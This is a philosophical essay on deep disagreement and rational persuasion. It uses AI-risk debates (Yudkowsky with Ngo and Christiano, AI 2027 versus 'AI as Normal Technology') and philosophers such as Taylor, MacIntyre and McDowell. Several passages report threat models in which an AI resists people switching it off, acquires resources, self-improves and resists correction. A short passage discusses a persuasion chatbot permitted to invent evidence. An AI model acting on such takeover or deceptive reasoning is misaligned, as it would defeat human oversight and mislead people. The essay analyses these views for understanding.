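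The forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their minds for reasons they already accepted, as the schoolteacher did about the moon. They had named a date, and when something happened sooner than they expected, they moved the date. If there is a certainty in this dispute, it is not about how fast AI will improve. But the project already expected rapid progress, so its revision does not show that sceptics have been persuaded.

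Sceptics have reason to reconsider one part of their case. They argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction, and that many important tasks would still need humans long after AI could do most of them. The AI Futures Project now gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A sceptic who accepted that forecast could no longer rely on a long delay, but could still argue that killing everyone is very difficult, that AI systems may never want to, and that people would respond to early signs of danger.

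In 2023 the participants forecast how their estimates of catastrophe would change if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics' median would rise from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's would fall from 25 to 20 per cent. AI has since solved problems of this kind. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* how an AI system had found the proof of a long-open conjecture about quantum computers. By the participants' own forecasts, such progress should have changed their estimates very little and left their dispute largely unsettled.

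Most of the project's other questions will have answers by 2030, and we will then know which side predicted the intervening years better. The institute has asked how far we should trust that side about 2100, but has no answer yet. Fogelin's baseball fans can settle who hit more triples by looking it up in the record book because they agreed beforehand on what it recorded. The two groups of forecasters have agreed to keep a record, but not on how much a good prediction about 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for the rest of the century. They could still try to agree on that before the results come in, while neither side knows whom the answer will favour.

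## AI researchers who argued until they had no more arguments

The forecasters gave their opinions as numbers, so we know how little they changed their minds, but we have only summaries of what they said to each other. We have a fuller record of a debate in September 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Richard Ngo. Ngo had written a report on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They debated in a chat channel over three sessions, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. MIRI published the logs almost unedited, together with later conversations that ran until the end of November. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) interviewed Ngo about the report and the debate.

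Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about AI alignment. Yudkowsky said at the start that he thought it was extremely difficult. Ngo was unsure how hard it would be, but was more hopeful because he expected AI systems to eventually do most of the work.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky thinks that within two years at most of someone building AGI, so many others will have it that one of them will make it powerful enough to destroy the world. He thinks the first builders must prevent this by using their AI for what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His example is building tiny self-replicating machines that melt the chips AI runs on. He does not propose doing this, but he thinks any act that would work needs an AI about as powerful as this one would.

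Ngo suggested that an AI might understand the world much better than people do without being inclined to act on it. He imagined one that learned only to prove theorems. He also pointed to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could do some reasoning but soon lost track of what it was doing. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns. He thought hard problems require deeper thinking, and that an AI capable of it would also be good at getting its own way. Similarly, he argued, a system cannot learn to drive red cars very well without also being able to drive blue ones.

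Ngo and Yudkowsky still had plenty of reasons to exchange at this point, and they agreed about more than their opening statements suggest. Both thought a machine could become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming dangerous. In comments on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. AI did help to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, but both men had allowed for this, so it does not show which of them was right. They disagreed about whether doing science is more like proving theorems or more like taking over the world, so Ngo asked what Yudkowsky thought these activities had in common.

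### The missing exercises

Yudkowsky replied that he had not had much luck explaining this to people. He suggested that Ngo instead correct for a bias, since people who don't know what two abilities have in common will think them easier to separate than they are. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. The appeal to bias therefore could not help either of them, because Ngo would already have to know whether the abilities share anything important to know which way to correct.

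In the second session, Yudkowsky said that people might need to do homework exercises before they could see the pattern he calls consequentialism, which is roughly the search for actions that will lead to a particular outcome. He did not know which exercises to set. He mentioned a story by the physicist Richard Feynman about students who had learned that "a medium with an index" polarises the light it reflects, but did not realise that this applied to sunlight on water. Yudkowsky had understood consequentialism in general only after working through three examples: human intelligence, evolution, and a time-travel story he was writing, in which events had to arrange themselves so that the traveller would go back and cause them. He said that when he talked people out of one supposedly safe AI design, they came up with a more complicated one, like inventors of perpetual motion machines.

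Yudkowsky had moved from giving reasons to something like teaching, which Godden thinks people can still do when ordinary reasons run out. Teaching through exercises can be rational, but Yudkowsky had none to give Ngo, who had offered to switch from arguing to learning. It was also hard for Ngo to tell whether he was missing a pattern or there was none to see. When he suggested that Yudkowsky trusted one very abstract idea too much, Yudkowsky replied that this might be what it feels like not to understand an abstraction. That may be true, but anyone with a mistaken theory could say the same to a critic.

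Soares then tried to explain the pattern himself. In his view, a plan that reliably changes the course of history must have steps that reinforce one another, like the light in a laser, and must correct for whatever gets in the way, including people who try to switch off the AI. We would therefore need a plan that overcomes every obstacle except us, which is a strange thing to ask for. Soares suspected that Ngo understood this argument and might even accept it, but that Ngo thought humanity could save itself with less laser-like systems. If Soares was right, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much weaker AI could do, and evidence can bear on that question.

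### Predictions in advance

In the third session, Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky's view of intelligence relies on. The theory describes an agent that weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are. Yudkowsky said it predicts that people want some things more than others and do what they think will get them. Ngo objected that everybody already knew this. He thought people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they have already seen, and that scientists guard against this by requiring predictions in advance.

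Yudkowsky compared Ngo to someone who hears that evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, and dismisses this as common sense. He also argued that we have only two examples of general problem-solvers, natural selection and human beings, and that anyone who refuses to reason from them will be relying on some other theory without admitting it. Soares thought the two men might disagree about which conclusions people may draw from which kinds of observations.

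Ngo and Yudkowsky accepted many of the same considerations and disagreed about how much weight to give them, so they were closer than a deep disagreement would suggest. Ngo granted that fitting past data is important evidence. Yudkowsky said that he would love to have a theory with detailed advance predictions, and that he was less confident without one. Yudkowsky also argued from Ngo's own standard. Ngo had described Paul Christiano's arguments for gradual AI progress as pretty strong, and Yudkowsky asked whether he had demanded advance predictions from those too. It was a good question, but the session ended before Ngo answered it.

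### One mind changed, and one reason withheld

Ngo said at the end of the discussion that he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but had not changed his mind much. He expected to move somewhat closer to those views after thinking them over, though probably not most of the way, and he did not know what would resolve the remaining disagreement.

Hours of argument about consequentialism had not moved Yudkowsky, but a fact about chip manufacturing changed his mind on a narrower question. He had compared a worldwide ban on advanced AI to a ban on the metalworking techniques needed for aeroplanes. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that metalworking goes on everywhere, whereas the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain. Nine days later Yudkowsky wrote that he had "updated somewhat". He now thought that a ban might need only as much international cooperation as the First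 World War had, rather than the Second, though he doubted that the ban would last.

In another exchange, Yudkowsky had a reason but would not give it. Ngo argued that culture and some small adaptations explain why humans can do so much more than chimpanzees, without any need to suppose a new kind of thinking, and that Yudkowsky had no convincing alternative. Yudkowsky answered that he had a more detailed account, but that the world would not benefit if he correctly listed what existing AI systems still lacked, since this could help people build AGI. He was not at bedrock, because he still had a justification. This made little difference to Ngo, who could only take Yudkowsky's word for it, and how far to trust Yudkowsky's judgement was part of what they were arguing about.

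### Christiano and the speed of change

Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would become dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who expected AI to transform the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution had.

Christiano accepts that AI progress could run away. He imagines AI making AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to only twelve months. But he thinks weaker systems will make a visible difference first, giving people about a year's warning rather than weeks. Yudkowsky expects people to see much less beforehand. He compares AI improving itself to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny difference can have enormous effects.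 A million neutrons become about 45 after 10,000 rounds if each leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but about 22 billion if each leads to 1.001.

One reader of the debate complained that Christiano and Yudkowsky never found a mathematical model that included what each of them thought important. A nuclear chain reaction might have served as one. The number of new neutrons produced per neutron can rise smoothly from 0.999 to 1.001, as Christiano would expect, and still have dramatic results, as Yudkowsky would expect. They could then have discussed how long AI's equivalent of that number is likely to stay close to 1.

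Yudkowsky and Christiano began to doubt that they understood each other. Yudkowsky was not sure that his "native language" had a short sentence for Christiano's phrase "is roughly as fast as the humans". Christiano could not tell whether Yudkowsky did not understand him, wasn't trying to, or was just being annoying. In such cases, Davidson advises looking for things both speakers hold true, and Christiano did something similar. He proposed measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how much stronger Go programs become as companies spend more on them. Yudkowsky understood these measures but doubted that the first mattered much, so this was not a problem of translation.

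Christiano also offered to bet on what would happen by 2025. Yudkowsky said he was happy to hear anything concrete, but that his more confident claims were about a later stage. It was fair of Christiano to press him, because Yudkowsky had said that AI's recent successes caught people with gradualist views "flatfooted", which implies that his own view had predicted better. Christiano thought any predictions from Yudkowsky's view about 2015 to 2020 had been "much more wrong than right". Yudkowsky thought events had gone even further in his direction than he had expected. Even so, that autumn he posted one item as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. He also said that a game-playing program called EfficientZero falsified Christiano's view, if the reports about it were true.

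### Two worldviews and eleven agreements

In April 2025, two groups published opposing accounts of AI's future. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually as it is adopted, much as electricity and the internet did. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, discusses why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027* and to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

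The two groups nevertheless published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which also mentions their "differing world views". It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where people from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others edited it until they thought it represented their views.

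The statement lists eleven agreements. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if people built and deployed it in the near future. They expected AI to match human experts on most existing tests within a few years, but would not have been surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight to Paris in 2029. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and should not be our only defence, that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments should watch for companies whose AI is rapidly improving itself in secret.

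The two sides continued to disagree about what holds AI back. *AI 2027* predicts that research will speed up dramatically once AI can do all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it will need feedback from use in the world, which takes time. They also expect people to keep control of AI by several means besides alignment. The other side expects those means to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

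Like the two people in Wisdom's garden, the researchers knew the same facts, expected much the same things to happen next, and still described the situation differently. But their long-term expectations differ a great deal, so events can settle a good part of the dispute. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027*, have revised their dates twice. In April 2025 their median estimates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint statement they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. In November 2026 their organisation moved its forecasts much earlier. By its higher estimates, AI will more likely than not outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, whereas the joint statement said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. This creates a near-term disagreement where the workshop's participants could not find any.

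Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would count against their view. The joint statement says that if people develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. To use that test, the two sides would have to agree how often an assistant may fail and still count as working.

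### The published objections

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people who dispute the risk of extinction from AI usually make their case in the media and seldom in academic journals. The paper first sets out the argument for the risk. It is hard to say exactly what we want, as King Midas discovered when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. An AI with almost any goal will have reason to keep itself running and acquire resources (instrumental convergence). It may also improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. It would then resist correction, and we would be unable to make it comply.

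A critic can reject any of these steps. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the self-improvement step because they think better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the laboratory. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told a newspaper that she does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong. She gave no argument in the passage that Swoboda and colleagues quote. A newspaper interview leaves little room for argument, but the passage suggests that sceptics sometimes rely on intuition too.

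Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI already does, for example through bias and misinformation. They argue that it also encourages investment, lets technology executives dominate the discussion of policy, and draws politicians towards distant problems. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that it has increased investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worries followed. They also point out that academics and campaigners, as well as executives, signed the best-known public statement about extinction.

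Extinction might be a real danger even if the critics are right that talking about it distracts from other problems. Their objection is about whose problems should come first, and it is strongest when money and attention are scarce. But Bristow and colleagues found that both camps support many of the same regulations and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, so neither has to give way on these points.

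### Sorting what is left

Many of the remaining disagreements are about predictions, such as how long self-improvement will take to get going and what governments will do. Events could change the researchers' minds, as they led the schoolteacher to give up her certainty about the moon. The two groups who wrote the joint statement are working on measurements that would show early which future we are heading for.

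Other differences are conceptual. Ngo calls an AI a consequentialist only if it chooses its actions in order to achieve goals, so an AI that merely writes plans for other people does not qualify. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is in the planning, whoever carries out the plan, because anyone could connect the planner to the real world with a line of code. Once they had explained what they meant, Yudkowsky accepted that Ngo's planner would be slightly safer, but they still disagreed about how much. Narayanan and Kapoor have an unusual concept of AGI. They think that whether a system is AGI depends on its environment as well as the system itself. If a laboratory built an AI that passed every test but had never worked in a hospital or an office, one side might say AGI had arrived and the other might deny it, without either being mistaken about the machine. They should first establish what each side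 means by "AGI". Comparing examples can then help them decide which concept is more useful.

The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. Yudkowsky asked Ngo which of his reasons for thinking alignment ought to be possible came from knowledge and not just ignorance. Ngo replied that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Christiano's essay. He thought Christiano assumed smooth progress and asked only whether the arguments against it might fail. He imagined an opposite essay that assumed sudden change and criticised the arguments for smoothness. This exercise is useful for either side, because a writer who finds both essays equally convincing will realise that the conclusions depended mostly on the starting assumptions.

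Values played a small part in both exchanges because everyone involved wanted humanity to survive, but they matter more in the argument about distraction. Wee's suggestion of long conversations with the people affected might help there, because a researcher who has only read about biased software may not realise what it does to someone who cannot get a job. Such conversations would not help anyone decide whether AI research can speed itself up.

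### Certainties or working assumptions

Some of these differences can reasonably be compared to certainties. The participants were well informed, patient and mostly polite, and they had a moderator, yet they still ended up telling each other to look again. They also interpreted the same events in opposite ways. Ngo cited the Covid lockdowns as a sign that governments will restrict new technologies at enormous cost. He meant this to show that Yudkowsky had picked the gloomiest interpretation, not to predict such restrictions. Yudkowsky recalled that American regulators had stopped hospitals from using their own tests. Each man relied on his general outlook to judge which of these facts was typical, much as we rely on a certainty to decide which reports to dismiss.

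However, a certainty normally goes unstated, and nobody seriously doubts it. Yudkowsky has stated his view of intelligence many times. He also told Ngo that they would not be having the debate if the matter were as certain as thermodynamics, and that he was keeping his mind open for a "miracle", meaning an outcome his model did not predict. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong. These outlooks seem to be assumptions of the kind that scientists often use to guide their research for years while knowing they could fail. The closest thing to a certainty is each side's idea of what AI most resembles, which is the step from chimpanzees to humans for Yudkowsky and electricity or the internet for Narayanan and Kapoor. But people can argue about a comparison, as Ngo did when he proposed a different explanation of what separates us from chimpanzees.

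Yudkowsky asked readers not to call anything he said in the debate his main idea, because he talks about whatever the other person is stuck on. If so, the transcripts are a poor guide to what he takes for granted, since people don't get stuck on what both sides find obvious. For example, he and Ngo argued for hours about what evolution implies about AI, and neither questioned whether evolution had happened.

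## What separates rational persuasion from other ways of changing minds

If Yudkowsky had found the right exercises and Ngo had come to agree with him, Ngo would probably have said that he now saw a pattern he had been missing. People taken in by cults say this too. Charles Taylor, Alasdair MacIntyre and John McDowell have each tried to explain how a person can be right to say it, even if no reason she accepted beforehand was enough to change her mind. Peter Winch doubted that anyone could give a general test for when she is right.

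### Taylor on gains in understanding

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), thinks people give up on settling moral disputes because they look for criteria, meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show who is right. In a deep dispute nobody can find any. Taylor proposes judging the move from one view to the other instead. The move is rational if we can plausibly describe it as a gain in understanding and could not plausibly describe the reverse move as one.

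We can sometimes persuade people rationally by explaining their view's difficulties better than they can. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they looked for whatever keeps pushing a cannonball after it leaves the cannon, and never found it. Galileo and his successors stopped assuming that continued motion needs a mover. They could then explain why the cannonball keeps moving and why their predecessors had failed to explain it.

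Taylor's next argument covers cases where the losing side has no such difficulty of its own. Older science tried to find each thing's place in a meaningful order, so it did not count useful machines as a sign of knowledge. Taylor says that if older and newer science had been compared before either had any results, neither could have won. But everyone knows, whatever their theory, that understanding something often helps us use it. Older thinkers had allowed for a few practical tricks, but could not explain why their rivals' successes kept growing.

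In his last argument, someone can trust a new view because of how they reached it, without comparing it with the old one. Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. Once he realises that people can, he is sure that he loves her. He trusts his new opinion because he knows he reached it by clearing up a confusion, much as someone who rubs her eyes and looks again trusts the second look. A friend could help him by pointing out the assumption.

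One objection is that every convert describes the new view as a gain. Suppose one sister joins a strict religious community and the other leaves it. The first says she used to be too proud to pray, and the second says she used to be too frightened to think. Each says that she has overcome a confusion and that her sister has fallen into one. Levy (2000) argues in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* that all the evidence Taylor gets from such transitions is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism.

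Taylor's best reply is that feeling less confused is not enough, and that people can sometimes check whether they were confused. Joe can ask himself whether he has ever resented someone he certainly loved. If he thinks of his brother, he can see that he was wrong to assume love rules out resentment, whatever he decides about Anne. If the sister who left discovers that the elders had been hiding her letters, she can show us the letters. But if neither sister has such evidence, Taylor's argument gives us no way to choose between them, and Levy is right about that case.

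Levy adds that even if Taylor's arguments succeeded, someone who went on rejecting the better view need not be irrational. This is true but less damaging than it sounds, because rational persuasion requires that the hearer be able to accept the new view rationally, which doesn't mean he would be irrational to refuse it. A student can reasonably adopt Cantor's way of comparing infinite collections and still think Galileo was reasonable not to use it.

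Taylor claims only that the new view is better than the old one, not that it is correct. He thinks a leap from one ultimate premise to another would be irrational, and that reason may never settle some disputes between very different cultures. He also admits that people may need more than argument to see their own society as one among many possible ones. He still calls this change a gain, because people do in fact live in many ways. Here he judges the change by the view people reach, regardless of what led them to it.

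### MacIntyre on explaining the rival

Taylor took much of this from MacIntyre, whose *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* appeared in 1977. MacIntyre begins with everyday shocks, such as when a man who believes his colleagues value him is suddenly fired. He has to work out what went wrong and whether he can still trust his judgement of people. He needs a new story that explains both how he could sensibly have believed what he did and how it misled him.

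MacIntyre later applied this to whole traditions of thought. According to Lutz's *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (2019), MacIntyre required people in a crisis to solve the problem that caused it, explain why their former account was open to that failure, and show how both fit into the longer history of their tradition.

A story can explain the past too easily, and an explanation of why a rival view failed is worth little unless it could turn out to be wrong. The man might decide that his colleagues had been plotting against him from the start. This would explain why he trusted them, since they were good at pretending, and why he was wrong to. It would also explain their birthday cards and any friend's doubts about the plot. He would do better to suppose that the firm lost its biggest customer in the spring, because he could find out if it hadn't.

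MacIntyre's account is also limited because it applies only when someone's tradition is in crisis. According to *MacIntyre, narrative rationality and faith* (2001), a believer in that position may find the answer in another tradition, and converting is then a move towards greater intelligibility. But a tradition that overcomes its own crisis has justified its claims, at least on that occasion. Livingstone and the rain doctor could each explain both the drought and the other man's view. Neither thought his own view had failed, so neither needed to look to the other's for an answer.

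People can also be wrong about whether their tradition has improved. Lutz gives the example of medieval philosophy after Thomas Aquinas, when leading Catholic thinkers followed Duns Scotus and William of Ockham and thought this was progress. MacIntyre, who defends Aquinas, thinks it was a decline, but a follower of Scotus could argue the reverse. MacIntyre replies that nobody can claim to have more than the best account so far, and that a later crisis may overturn it. He contrasts Hamlet, who learns that his whole way of judging may fail him, with Jane Austen's Emma, who finds out that she was mistaken and simply believes the next thing. He complains that most philosophers have been like Emma.

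### McDowell and Bernard Williams

Suppose a man never visits his elderly mother and does not care that she is lonely. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Bernard Williams held that reason can move someone only if it is connected to something that already motivates him. If the man likes to think of himself as a decent son, we can appeal to that. If nothing he cares about would lead him to visit her, however clearly he thought, then on Williams's view we could call him selfish or cruel, but we would be bluffing if we told him he had a reason to go.

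The reasons in section 612 of *On Certainty* run out at the same point, when nothing the hearer already accepts will persuade him. In *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), McDowell defends conversion beyond that point, meaning a change in what someone cares about that does not start from what he already cares about. McDowell would say that the son had a reason to visit all along. A better upbringing would have taught him to notice it, but as an adult he may need something like a conversion. The change isn't irrational just because reasoning did not bring it about, since what matters is that he now sees his mother's situation correctly.

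McDowell's account is the easiest of the three to abuse, because a missionary can say that his converts now see correctly, and so can the king's tutors. If only the result matters, a drug that made the son pity his mother would do as well as a month of living with her. McDowell can fairly answer that he is explaining what reasons people have, not which ways of changing them are proper, and that we always judge a son's behaviour from some view of what children owe their parents. But this does not tell us how the drug differs from the month. One difference is that during the month the son would be responding to his mother. If she turned out to be cheerful and busy, he would stop pitying her, whereas the drug would work whatever she was like.

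Philosophers have not settled the dispute about reasons. Finlay (2009) thinks everyone has misunderstood Williams's argument, which he finds "perplexingly weak" on the usual interpretations. Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, finds that newer arguments for Williams's conclusion, including some based on how we reason with one another, do not establish it either. So McDowell's view remains possible, but a convert who appeals to it still has to show that she sees correctly.

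### Winch on honest and dishonest arguments

Winch discussed persuasion in an unpublished lecture, "Reason and Persuasion", and Hertzberg illustrates its point with a scene from a novel by the Finnish writer Väinö Linna. A tenant farmer has cleared swampy land that belongs to a vicarage. The new vicar's wife wants it back, but the vicar objects that the tenant has a kind of right to it because he cleared it. She replies that the vicar must then find whoever cleared the vicarage's other fields and give those fields to them. This could be a good argument if the couple were trying to find out what the law allowed, but she uses it to stop her husband from thinking about justice.

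Hertzberg concludes that no formal feature separates valid argument from manipulative persuasion, so we have to look at what people are doing with their words in each case. Winch, following Wittgenstein, thought that one of the main roots of sophistry is concealing what is going on, from others or from oneself. He did not think that it comes from using persuasion instead of argument.

Without a rule, however, any manipulator can claim that his is one of the honest cases. Nor can we identify manipulation by concealment, since the vicar's wife conceals very little, and Hertzberg calls her use of argument unabashed. Winch does mention that people will stop taking notice of a speaker who goes too far, but this constraint protects the vicar better than the tenant, who cannot easily stop listening to his landlord. The best reply on Winch's behalf is that we can judge without a rule, much as a doctor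 has no formula for good health but still has questions she asks most of her patients.

### Five questions

The objections to these accounts suggest questions to ask about any attempt to change someone's mind:

1. Does the method use the person's own judgement? Taylor's arguments do, because they all depend on something the hearer cannot honestly deny.
2. Would it work as well for a falsehood? The drug would.
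3. Is the persuader equally exposed to change? If the same considerations could change his own mind, he has less chance to use them as a trick.
4. Can the convert say what the old view got wrong? This is MacIntyre's demand, with the addition that her explanation could itself turn out to be wrong.
5. Can the step be undone? Hamlet could change his mind again, and a convert should be able to.

They are not conditions that every case must meet, and a bad answer to one may matter less if the others have good answers. Here they are for the nine cases:

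| Case and method | Own judgement? | As good for a falsehood? | Persuader exposed? | Can say what was wrong? | Can be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle: counting its correct answers | Yes, the Azande already check it | No, the count could favour it | Only if the visitor would accept a good score | Yes, how often it failed | Yes |
| Missions: Livingstone and Sechele | Reading used it, fear did not | Fear, yes | Hardly, though Everett was | No record that he did | Partly |
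| A people we cannot translate | No persuasion could begin | – | – | – | – |
| The king: Moore's lessons | Yes, he relies on his own register | Less well | On details, not on the age of the earth | Yes, it needed too many exceptions | Yes, with difficulty |
| The moon: news reports | Yes | Much less well | Reporters would have had to report a failure | Yes | Yes |
| Infinite collections: pairing | Yes | A misleading arrangement can work too | Yes, if students can answer back | It was incomplete, not wrong | Yes, she can use either test |
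| Flat earth: the trip, and the chatbot | Yes, both | The trip, no; the chatbot, if it may lie | Duffy was; the model was not | Campanella could, about the map | Yes |
| Forecasters: debate and cruxes | Yes | Less well once results come in | Yes, both sides | Hardly anyone moved | Yes |
| AI researchers: argument and examples | Yes | Hard to tell without the exercises | Yes, both sides | Yudkowsky could, about chips | Yes |

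### The hard entries

The people we cannot translate have only one entry because persuasion has to start from a view that somebody already holds. We could perhaps use food to train them to act differently, but we would not know what they had come to believe.

Any judgment of the chatbot depends heavily on describing its method correctly. A model that may invent evidence persuades people of falsehoods about as well as truths, but a model that must be accurate does not. A researcher who knows the model's instructions can tell which kind it is. A participant could not reliably tell, so during the conversation she has to trust whoever set it up. She needs less trust if she later checks the model's claims, for example by looking up when Prince Charles remarried.

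Sechele's case is awkward because he could judge the Bible only after someone had taught him to read. Requiring a person to use his own judgement at every step would rule out most teaching. A fairer test is whether the method leaves him better able to judge, even against his teacher. Learning to read did this for Sechele, as the editor of the missionary magazine discovered, but being frightened by the last judgement did not. Sechele also left no explanation of what was wrong with rainmaking, and he later employed rainmakers again. He seems to have added Christianity to his beliefs without finding the error that MacIntyre would look for.

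The persuader also need not be as likely to change his mind as the hearer. Moore cannot sincerely wonder whether the earth is older than the king. Johnson thinks that a person can hold such certainties humbly, provided that both sides care about the truth, and that this offers a constructive way to settle disputes. He calls this approach non-rational because certainties do not respond to reasons, but it affects how people use reasons. A humble Moore would tell the king which steps are proofs and which are comparisons, and would thank him for the correction about his grandfather. The chatbot's conclusion was set before the conversation began, as a barrister's is, but a barrister faces someone who argues the opposite case.

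Patterson (2014), in *The Methodological Usefulness of Deep Disagreement*, gives a further reason for persuaders to leave their own views open to change. Like Lugg, he thinks that arguments often end in a position nobody held at the start, and a persuader who has ruled out changing his mind cannot help find it.

We should ask whether the convert could change her mind again if she found good reason to, not whether the step can be undone, since nobody can unlearn reading and the king will not forget what he saw in the register. What she would lose may hold her back more than her beliefs do, as Everett found. Groups that cut members off from everyone they used to know make leaving hard in the same way. Other people may also have to live with the step, as the wives whom Sechele sent away did.

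### Facts, concepts, practices and values

The question about falsehoods is most useful in disputes over facts, because events can contradict the persuader's claims. The sun might have set while Duffy's group was watching, and the 1969 landing might have failed. The forecasters and the AI researchers also disagreed about facts, but mostly about the future, so fewer events could have contradicted either side so far. Since hardly anyone in these two cases changed their mind, we learn less from applying the five questions to them.

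In a dispute over concepts, a person who changes her mind may not have held any false belief. Before Cantor, people's concept of "as many as" worked well for comparing finite collections, such as flocks of sheep. To judge whether the change was rational, we should therefore ask what she could not do with the old concept and whether she can do it with the new one. People can also be won over to a worse concept, so we should ask whether she has lost anything she needed. The same questions apply when two sides mean different things by "AGI".

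Disagreements about practices are harder to settle because people have to act in the meantime. Two astronomers can wait for a better telescope, but a village in a drought either uses the rain medicines or does not. The method that makes the best use of people's judgement may be the one they can least risk, as Livingstone's trial was for the Bakwena. A persuader who proposes a test should consider who would be harmed if he is wrong.

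None of the nine cases is mainly about values, though Fogelin's examples of abortion and quotas partly are. In disputes about values, it is hardest to say what a falsehood would be. Taylor advises looking for special pleading. Even the Nazis, he notes, did not openly reject the ban on killing people. They claimed that their victims were not really human or had committed terrible crimes, and reason can show that such claims are false. Opponents of votes for women increasingly had to argue in the same way, granting that women were human beings and then explaining why, unfortunately, they could not be treated like men.

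Patterson makes a similar point about abortion. People belong to several groups at once, so someone who supports legal abortion can ask an opponent "What if it was your sister?" and appeal to what he believes as a brother. These methods work only on an opponent who already partly accepts the principle. They would not help with the man who does not care about his mother, unless he cares about something else that gives him a reason to care about her. If he doesn't, the only hope is the sort of conversion McDowell describes, and people who disagree about what sons owe their mothers will also disagree about whether the conversion was an improvement.

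### Where a relativist would refuse

The old counsellors of the Bakwena knew the difference between attending prayers and believing without having to be taught it. This counts against a relativist who might say that the question about a person's own judgement comes from a society that admires independent thinkers.

The relativist has a better objection to the words "falsehood" and "wrong". *More about MacIntyre* (2006), a blog post, describes MacIntyre's example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to both the native Irish community and that of the English plantation owners. He has to call the same place Doire Colmcille when speaking to the Irish and Londonderry when speaking to the English. He has no neutral name for it, because using either name takes a side on whose it is. A relativist thinks that using the word "false" also takes a side whenever people with different standards meet.

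Without using the word "rational", each side can ask whether a method of persuasion would have worked as well for the opposite view. Livingstone and the rain doctor disagreed about what God had said, but both could have seen that a story about the end of the world will frighten people whichever god it mentions. The Azande ask something similar when they check their oracle with a second fowl. They would understand why someone might distrust a way of teaching that could make people believe anything.

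A relativist who accepts the questions in this form concedes very little. He can still say that the questions are ours, that no neutral ranking puts them above other people's, and that someone who does not care about the answers has overlooked nothing by her own standards. Levy concludes that we cannot avoid this much relativism if we accept Taylor's picture of reasoning, and the five questions do not give us a way to avoid it.

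The relativist loses more by rejecting these distinctions altogether. He could no longer say, even by his own standards, how Sechele's reading lessons differed from his whips, or how the schoolteacher's newspapers differed from schoolbooks whose editor gradually removed a massacre. He could say only that people used to believe one thing and now believe another. Many people are drawn to relativism because they think Europeans had no right to impose their world-picture on Africans. To make that complaint, they need to distinguish between imposing a belief on people and giving them the means to judge it.
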